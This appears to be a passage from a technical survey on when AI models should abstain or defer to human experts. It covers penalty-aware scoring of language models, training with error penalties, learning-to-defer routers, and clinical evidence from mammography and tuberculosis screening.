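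In another exam response, a model stated 95% confidence with a penalty of 8 and reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. Answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, so abstaining would be a mistake. This kind of response could be confused with risk aversion, because an agent that maximizes CVaR at the 5% level would also abstain at 95% confidence. But that agent would follow its rule consistently, whereas this model answered in many cases where its chances were far worse.

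### Is stated confidence the model's real estimate?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model states may not be the estimate that guides its decision. A model might write "70%" while something in its internal processing corresponds to 95%, in which case answering at a penalty of 10 would be consistent with the higher figure.

The objection affects some of their results more than others. For example, they report that at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the threshold rule in only 26% of cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a figure that depends entirely on the stated numbers. The flat abstention rate doesn't depend on them, because whatever a model's internal estimates are, moving the threshold from 9% to 99% should change its decision on every question where the estimate lies in between. A model following the rule would have a flat abstention rate only if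 nearly all its estimates were above 99% or below 9%. On an exam where these models got most answers wrong, estimates above 99% would be far too confident, which is no better for a user than ignoring the penalty.

For models with open weights, researchers can measure a more direct signal. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* showed Qwen3-14B its own answers to trivia questions and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". A right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one 78% of the time. A scorer trained on 8,000 labeled answers, using only the question and the answer, rated the right answer higher 85% of the time. The model's own judgment was therefore informative but left out something that a trained scorer could use. The experiment covers one mid-sized model and doesn't show which signal, if any, determines whether a model chooses to answer.

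### Scores of the newest models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in which a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores 0, with total scores ranging from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In 2026, the company listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33, Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and GPT-5.5 at 20. By the fall, it listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

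The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the highest score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly.

These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions and gave no full answer to another 9%. So when it didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. If it behaved the same way under a heavier penalty, its total would fall below zero at a penalty of about 6.6 points. RiskEval measures whether a model's behavior changes with the penalty, which a benchmark with one fixed penalty can't measure.

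Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%. The rate is not very informative by itself, because a model that always abstains has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B ranks third at 8%, though it has under 2 billion parameters and is unlikely to know many of the answers.

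AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests a different ability. It includes questions that nobody could answer as asked, for example because a fact is missing or a premise is false. Mohamadi and colleagues cite it among several studies in which models became worse at abstaining after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the training that produces reasoning models. Those studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models may not have the same weakness, since scores on AA-Omniscience have risen.

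### Splitting the decision into steps

Since the models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* could calculate expected values but rarely did so during an exam, the team split the task into three separate requests:

1. The model answers the question, with no mention of scoring.
2. It receives the question and its answer, and states its confidence.
3. It receives all of this and the scoring rule, and decides whether to submit the answer.

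With a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer, sending the three steps as separate requests raised the average score of six models from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from −0.57 to −0.16 on medical exam questions, and from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA. Putting the same steps into a single prompt didn't reliably help. Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate requests.

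The separate requests take more time and cost more money, and on two of the three tests the average model would still have done better by never answering. A developer could replace the third request with a line of code that compares the stated confidence with the threshold, as Wang and colleagues did after the fact. This would eliminate the arithmetic errors, but the stated confidence would still be too high.

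### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues change the training instead, with a method called Reinforced Hesitation. In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

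The effect was more gradual with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 10 to the published rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and removed only one right answer in 100. The heavier penalty removed another 3.5 errors per 100 but also about 25 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 7 points.

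Training fixes how readily each of these models abstains. A hospital that handles both routine and dangerous questions would need several models, or one that adjusts to the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty and stating it in each question. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better.

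### Training or filtering?

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) also tried to train one model, Qwen3-14B, to follow a stated confidence threshold, and compared this with filtering its answers afterward. Prompts told the model to answer only if its confidence was above the threshold, and the rewards penalized errors based on that threshold. The test used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which had not appeared in training.

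Making the penalty depend on the requested threshold had no clear benefit. The average score on the TriviaQA question set was higher than with a fixed penalty, but the difference changed sign between training runs and its interval included zero. Raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the acceptance rate by only about 2 percentage points with either penalty.

The training method may be part of the problem. It samples eight responses to a question and reinforces those that score better than the others. If all eight are answers and none are abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the differences between the scores don't change. The model can learn from the threshold only when some of the responses are abstentions.

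This is consistent with the success of Reinforced Hesitation with fixed penalties. In an earlier round with the same base model, the October team found that training with an error penalty raised the TriviaQA score by 0.17 over training on accuracy alone. Penalizing errors works in both studies, but teaching one model to adjust to different penalties has mostly failed so far.

Filtering worked better on TriviaQA. The filter left the original model unchanged and released only answers whose estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold.

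| Filter, TriviaQA | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability, uncorrected | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Model's own probability, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained scorer, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Recalibration alone moved the score from negative to positive without changing the order of the answers. The trained scorer then answered more questions with fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the recalibrated filter released only two of 2,000 answers.

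On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the trained scorer averaged −0.012, slightly worse than never answering. The team had calibrated it on TriviaQA, so this is another case of calibration failing under distribution shift. The grading also counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a listed one. A partial human check found 40 right answers among those marked wrong, but regrading them barely changed the scorer's advantage on TriviaQA.

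On this evidence, a filter is the more practical choice for a hospital that can collect its own labeled cases. The hospital can change the threshold at any time without retraining the model, and testers can check the filter's probabilities separately from the model's answers.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

All the tests so far offer two options, answering and abstaining. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models three: diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information, or hand the case to a clinician. They made four versions of each of 50 synthetic patient cases, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence, for a total of 200 situations. The models weren't told how much evidence was still hidden.

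The 2026 models Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of the patients, while Qwen still asked for more information on half of them. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since GPT-5.6 Terra ran with reasoning switched off and the other two used default settings.

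Yang and Wu compared the item Qwen chose to ask about with one picked at random from the same patient's hidden evidence. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing its chosen item and 57% of the time after seeing a random one. Those diagnoses were right 65% of the time with the chosen item and 67% with the random one. The chosen items may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate, though with 105 comparisons, even the difference in how often it gave one could be due to chance.

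They also tested Qwen with only two options, diagnosing and abstaining.

| Qwen, 200 situations | Right | Wrong | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

With the extra option, Qwen made 27 fewer right diagnoses and 2 fewer wrong ones. Even if asking loses no points, the option improves the score only if a wrong diagnosis loses more than 13.5 times as many points as a right one earns. Part of the drop in right diagnoses comes from the test's design, which recorded no diagnosis in the 25 of 200 situations where Qwen asked for more information when none was left. In a clinic, someone would have told Qwen that there was no more information and let it decide again.

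## Deferral: handing a case to a person

Abstention leaves open who decides the case, but deferral assigns it to a named person, so a tester can count that person's errors along with the model's.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 chest films through a model. The model keeps 800 of them and makes 24 errors. It passes the other 200 to a radiologist, who makes 40 more. The model's selective risk is only 3%, but patients receive 64 wrong diagnoses in all. The radiologist would have made 60 errors reading all 1,000 films.

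The radiologist would have made 20 errors on the 800 films that the model kept, a rate of 2.5%, because 40 of the radiologist's 60 errors were on the hard films. The model looks more accurate if its 3% error rate is compared with the radiologist's overall rate of 6%. A hospital can measure radiologists' error rate on the kept films only by having them read a sample of those films too.

Deferral might still be worthwhile here, because it saves 800 readings and adds four errors. It is the better choice if saving 200 readings is worth more than preventing one error.

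### The loss of the whole system

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the system loss, which covers both the model and the person:

L = E[(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m, y) + c(x))]

In this formula, h(x) is the model's answer to case x, m is the person's answer, y is the truth, ℓ is the loss from an answer, and c(x) is the cost of the person's time. The router is the part of the system that sets r(x), which is 1 if the person decides the case and 0 if the model does. In the example, the system loss is 0.064 plus the total cost of the 200 readings divided by 1,000, the number of films.

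The system loss is an average over separate cases, so the best router picks whoever has the lower expected loss on each one. Suppose every error loses 1 point, the model's best answer has probability p(x), and the person is right with probability e(x) on cases that look like this one to the router. The router should defer when

1 − e(x) + c(x) < 1 − p(x)

Whether to defer depends on the person's expected loss as well as the model's uncertainty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), who named learning to defer, proved in *Predict Responsibly* that abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every input. In their example, a model is unsure about melanomas without pigment but should still answer if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them.

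The same thing can happen with the 200 deferred films. Suppose half of them come from patients who have had lung surgery, which the radiologist can look up in their records, and the other half show very faint shadows.

| Films | Number | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 800 | 24 | 20 |
| Earlier lung surgery | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Faint shadows | 100 | 20 | 35 |
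| All | 1,000 | 74 | 60 |

A confidence threshold defers both groups, because the model's confidence is much lower on them than on the rest. Deferring only the surgery films results in 24 + 5 + 20 = 49 errors, which is fewer than the model or the radiologist would make alone, and it halves the radiologist's work.

Madras and colleagues tested this idea on records of US criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. They simulated a decision maker with extra information, but reversed its answers about younger defendants 30% of the time. This decision maker was less accurate overall than the model. The trained router deferred fewer cases involving younger defendants and more involving older ones, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone.

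### When the person makes rare, severe errors

Counting all errors equally can hide severe mistakes by the person as well as the model. Suppose a minor error loses 1 point and a severe one loses 5. The radiologist's 40 errors on the deferred films include two severe ones, both on faint shadows, while all the model's errors are minor.

| Policy | Total loss | CVaR, worst 1% of the 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|
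| Defer all 200 films | 72 | 1.8 |
| Defer none | 74 | 1.0 |
| Defer only the surgery films | 49 | 1.0 |

If the router can't distinguish the two groups, a risk-neutral hospital defers all 200 films and a hospital that minimizes CVaR defers none. If the model had made the severe errors instead, risk aversion would have strengthened the case for deferring.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns this into a rule for single cases. With a cutoff v, the router defers when the person's expected loss above v is lower than the model's:

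E[max(ℓ(m, y) + c(x) − v, 0) | x] < E[max(ℓ(h(x), y) − v, 0) | x]

In the example, the cutoff is 1 and readings are free, so only severe errors count, and the average loss can break ties. As in training on CVaR, the cutoff depends on all the patients, so the right choice for one patient depends on the others.

A person's rate of severe errors is hard to estimate. For example, two severe errors in 200 readings are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.6%.

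### Training the model and the router together

The most obvious way to build a router is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the capacity of a simple model. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the person classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can separate classes only with a straight line. A line fitted to all the cases separates the classes poorly in both groups. If training takes the person into account, the line can fit the smaller group and the router can defer the larger group to the person.

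Minimizing the system loss directly is hard. Networks learn by small adjustments that reduce the loss, but the system loss counts errors, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the usual one for each possible answer, make all the outputs q sum to 1, and minimize

−log q(true answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

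The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards deferring, but only on training cases that the person got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output for an answer with probability p becomes p / (1 + e), and the "defer" output becomes e / (1 + e). If the best answer has a probability of 70% and the person is right 80% of the time (e = 0.8), the outputs are 0.39 and 0.44, so the system defers. Dividing both by 1 + e doesn't change which is larger, so the highest output always follows the deferral rule for free readings, a property statisticians call consistency.

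Consistency is a weaker guarantee for real networks, which can represent only a limited set of functions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training with this surrogate, or with several of its successors, may not find a model and router that never err, even if the network could represent them.

Hospitals often can't retrain the model, because regulators approved it in a fixed form or the vendor won't share it. Two-stage routing leaves the model unchanged and trains only the router, using cases where the model's output, the person's answer and the truth are all known. Because the model is unchanged, it can't specialize in the cases that the person finds hard.

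### Several experts

When several people are available, the router should defer to the one most likely to be right, if that person is more likely to be right than the model. The natural way to extend the surrogate is to add one "defer" output per person, but *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. If 20 of 32 experts are right about a training image, the loss contains 20 terms that reward deferring and only one that rewards the model for predicting the correct label itself.

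They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. Their alternative gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output, so experts and possible answers don't share a fixed total probability.

| System accuracy | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Extended surrogate | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
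| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

With the extended surrogate, access to experts made the system worse than the model alone. The problem was much smaller with real people. In a test with 20 human answers per photograph, the extended surrogate reached 95.6% and separate outputs reached 96.2%, compared with 88.9% for the model alone. However, most of the network was frozen in that test, which limited how much training could degrade the model.

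The same paper suggests that two-stage routing loses little accuracy. On pictures of clothing, joint training with shared features reached about 95.9% accuracy. Separate networks for the model and the router reached about 95.5%, whether trained jointly or in two stages.

### Limited staff

The deferral rule may select 300 films on a day when the radiologist has time for only 100. The hospital should then defer the 100 films with the largest expected gain, which is the model's expected loss minus the radiologist's. If the model has a 45% chance of being wrong about one film and the radiologist has a 40% chance, deferring that film prevents 0.05 errors on average. If the chances for a second film are 20% and 2%, deferring it prevents 0.18. Ranking films by the model's uncertainty would wrongly put the first film ahead of the second.

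Using the expected gain is equivalent to raising the cost of a reading, c(x), until only 100 films qualify. The problem becomes harder with several people who have different skills and workloads. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case together with unequal costs of errors.

Distribution shift can make the estimates for both the model and the person wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of epistemic uncertainty to switch between deferral policies. It reports better results than existing methods in fraud detection with limited staff time and few human decisions to learn from.

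Alves, Leitão and colleagues point out in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* that many benchmarks use simplistic simulated experts because human decisions are expensive to collect. Good results on these benchmarks show that a router can learn the simulated experts' pattern of errors, but not that real experts' errors follow that pattern.

### People whose accuracy changes

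A person's accuracy also varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The person's chance of being right therefore depends on the time t as well as the case x, so the router should compare p(x) with e(x, t).

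Mou and colleagues built routers that learn how a person's accuracy changes over a session. One version also uses feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested the routers on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy varied over time in the same way as that of three real annotators. For one annotator, system accuracy rose from 90.4% with an ordinary router to 93.8%. For the other two, it rose by about 2 points and 1 point. Replaying the annotators' actual answers produced similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance.

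On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.837. The team based the simulated radiologist's decline on a study of fatigue but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the learned pattern of accuracy over a session. Withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on deferred cases. If the system stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't see whether the radiologist has recovered, so it needs to defer an occasional case to check.

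### The mix of cases people receive

Deferral can change how accurate people are. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training cases. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. This may be sensible, since models are often worse on rare conditions, but the person then sees an unusual mix of cases. In other datasets, where the team made one class rare in training, that class was sometimes about 90% of the deferred cases.

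In an experiment on how such a mix affects people, 226 participants each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They were right about smooth galaxies 72% of the time when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They were also less accurate on galaxies that were not smooth when those made up most of the images. They may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers.

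The participants weren't professionals, and nobody told them about the mix or whether their answers were right. Research on airport and cancer screening has found the opposite problem, that people miss targets because they are rare. It is therefore uncertain which effect would occur in a hospital, but either would undermine the deferral rule, which assumes the person's accuracy is fixed.

Suppose a model has a 33% chance of error on a group of smooth galaxies. People tested on an even mix of smooth and other galaxies have an error rate of 28%, so the router defers to them. If 90% of the deferred images are smooth, their error rate rises to 38%, and the model would have done better. A hospital should therefore measure its radiologists' accuracy on the mix of cases that the router will send them.

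### CoDoC

An early and much-cited medical test of deferral is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. In the preprint, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe a two-stage router that sees only the confidence score of a fixed model. It works as follows:

1. The team collects cases with a known outcome, the model's score and the clinicians' decision.
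2. CoDoC estimates how accurate the model and the clinicians are at each score, and smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't dominate.
3. It defers in the ranges of scores where the clinicians do better, given a chosen trade-off between missed disease and false alarms.

The table gives sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity, in that order, for selected tests. The tuberculosis rows show two of the five commercial systems the team tested.

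| Setting | Clinicians | Model alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, two readers and arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, system 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, system 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

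The UK test covered 25,856 women. Compared with the usual double reading, deferral cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract also reports 25% fewer false positives, but the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%, with the share of healthy women called back falling from 3.9% to 3.1%. The US result looks stronger, but its test set contained only about 30 cancers.

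All of these tests were retrospective. The team combined the model's scores with decisions that clinicians had already made, so no clinician knew that a model had deferred a case. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024) later evaluated a narrower division of labor in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*. Their model identifies mammograms that aren't suspicious for cancer, to reduce false alarms.

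### Is the person the safe option?

Designers often treat deferral as the cautious choice, which assumes that the person is more reliable than the model on the deferred cases. In the CoDoC results, whether people did better than the model depended on the setting. The model had higher sensitivity and specificity than a single UK reader, but lower than two readers with arbitration. A different model did far worse than the US readers.

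The tuberculosis results challenge the assumption most clearly. Dvijotham and colleagues report that all five systems outperformed the radiologists, although two did so by at most 0.3 percentage points at the published settings. Deferral gave no significant improvement for the two strongest systems. The team then let the router use up to ten ranges of scores and fitted them to the test data, which should have made deferral look better than it could be in practice. Even so, deferral barely improved on the systems alone.

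A person can still be useful without being more accurate than the model. System 3 and the radiologists were almost equally accurate but made different mistakes, so deferral raised specificity by 5 points at a similar sensitivity. As models improve, fewer cases will meet the condition for deferral unless people also improve or have information that the model lacks.

An inaccurate person can also help if their errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts track daily changes well but are always too high. The paper's system pays for an expert's answer and then corrects it. On four test streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used answers unchanged. This is not deferral in the strict sense, because the expert's answer isn't the final decision.

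The loss also has to include everything the person contributes. Radiologists looking for tuberculosis may notice other diseases that the software ignores, but the comparison in the table doesn't count these findings. The comparison is also based on only three radiologists.

Finally, the best alternative to the model may not be a person. In the tuberculosis study, X-rays were used to decide who should have a laboratory sputum test. When the model is unsure, the clinic could skip the radiologist and order the test. Deferring to the radiologist makes sense only if it has a lower expected loss, including the cost of the reading, than either accepting the model's answer or ordering the test immediately.

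## Testing abstention and deferral in real use

Hospitals usually test deferral on stored cases. They take films that a model and a radiologist have both read, apply the router and count the errors in the answers the system would have used. In the example with 1,000 films, this gives 64 errors. This estimate depends on the radiologist still making 40 errors on the 200 deferred films after learning that a model had deferred them, and on someone reading them in time. It also counts wrong diagnoses rather than patients harmed.

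A silent trial runs the model on current patients without showing its output to the staff treating them. The hospital can measure how many cases the model would defer on a busy Monday and how often it is wrong about films from the hospital's own scanners, but not how staff would react to its output.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

In live use, a hospital has the model's answers for the cases the model kept and the radiologist's answers for the cases it deferred. Comparing the two error rates is misleading because the deferred cases are usually harder. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) analyze deferral as if it were a medical treatment and estimate its effect on the deferred cases.

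The effect of deferral is easy to measure if the hospital also stores the model's answers on deferred cases. In the example, the model would have made 50 errors on the 200 deferred films, and the radiologist made 40. Deferral raised accuracy on those films by 5 percentage points, but accuracy over all 1,000 films rose by only 1 point because the other 80% were not deferred. Most papers report only the overall change, which can make useful deferral look trivial.

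Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, for example because a vendor won't disclose them to an auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, a method that economists apply to policies with a cutoff, such as a scholarship for everyone above a certain exam score:

1. Each case has a deferral score, and the system defers every case at or above a threshold.
2. The tester estimates how accurate the model is just below the threshold and how accurate the person is just above it.
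3. The gap between the two estimates at the threshold is the effect of deferring a case there.

Suppose the model is right about 82% of the films just below the threshold and the radiologist is right about 88% of those just above it. The films on the two sides are nearly alike, so deferring films near the threshold raises accuracy on them by about 6 percentage points. The hospital should defer more films if preventing about six errors is worth having a radiologist read 100 more films.

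The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Continuity.** The accuracy that the model would have, and the accuracy that the person would have, don't jump at the threshold.
- **No interference.** The result for one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers.

The second assumption fails if a long queue makes the radiologist hurry. It also fails if the mix of cases affects accuracy, as Pesenti and colleagues found with galaxy images. Continuity fails if staff can move a case across the threshold, for example by re-entering a measurement. Palomba and colleagues warn that it may also fail if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. But a hospital that wants to know the effect of deferral in its own practice could reasonably count that effort as part of the effect.

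Nobody can verify continuity directly, but testers can look for evidence against it by checking whether scores pile up on one side of the threshold, whether patients just above and just below it differ in age or sex, and whether similar jumps appear at made-up thresholds. One of the paper's five datasets, also of galaxies, failed the first and last checks.

The method needs a lot of data because it uses only cases near the threshold. On the real datasets, most of the estimates could have been due to chance, and the chest X-ray test set had fewer than 900 films. The result also doesn't apply to cases far from the threshold. A hospital that can experiment could get a clearer answer by deciding at random who reads the films close to the threshold.

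### Evidence from breast screening

The largest prospective studies come from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

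*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them and before the next is due (or within two years of the last). The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

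| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI support does not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20, but the data are still compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

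The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

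MASAI assigned examinations to one or two readers based on estimated cancer risk, not the model's uncertainty. An examination with an obvious tumor gets a score of 10 and two readers, even though the prediction has little uncertainty. An examination with a more uncertain prediction may get an 8 and only one reader. The trial is good evidence that a hospital can safely vary the number of readers, but it doesn't test Chow's rule or any other rule that defers uncertain cases.

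The German PRAIM study came closer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labeled examinations with very low suspicion scores "normal", could raise an alert for those with very high scores, and made no prediction for the rest. Radiologists still read every examination. The alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, so it couldn't influence the first reading.

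With the AI software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women for more tests. But the study wasn't randomized, and radiologists could choose their software for each examination. Some read the examinations labeled "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious cases. This left more cancers in the comparison group, and the team had to replace its analysis plan. Before statistical adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so about half of the estimated difference comes from the adjustment. Testing the model on stored examinations could not have revealed that radiologists would use its labels to choose their software.

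In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the model confidently labeled "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a label. This may be a sensible use of time or a sign of over-reliance. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers by overruling the "normal" label, but only follow-up can show how many they missed. They also saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Follow-up is also needed to show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

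Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the "normal" examinations unread would have removed 57% of the reading work, with a detection rate still 16.7% higher than with standard reading. The calculation doesn't count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, so it can't establish that leaving these examinations unread is safe.

### How people respond to a model's uncertainty

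People who know that a model has abstained don't always behave as they would without the model. The earlier section on abstention described an experiment in which 259 clinicians assessed patients with respiratory failure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of that experiment, gives the results for treatment decisions on the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong.

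| | No AI | AI scores shown | Notice that AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores stopped clinicians from overtreating, but it didn't reduce the number of missed treatments. Fatigue may explain some of the increase in missed treatments, because every clinician saw the cases without AI first. The comparison between showing and hiding the scores doesn't have this problem, since the team randomly assigned clinicians to those two groups.

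Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. Experience with these tools may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Everyone in the abstention group had to confirm that a missing score didn't mean the condition was unlikely, so explaining abstention to clinicians isn't enough to prevent the additional missed treatments.

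A deferral notice can also help. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photographs. For each, participants saw the model's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. People were significantly more accurate when they saw the notice without the prediction. The result may differ from the clinical study's because these participants had only one question to answer, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some conditions and not for others. A hospital therefore has to test its own screen, including the exact wording.

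Showing a confidence score also has mixed effects. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. An AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
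| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

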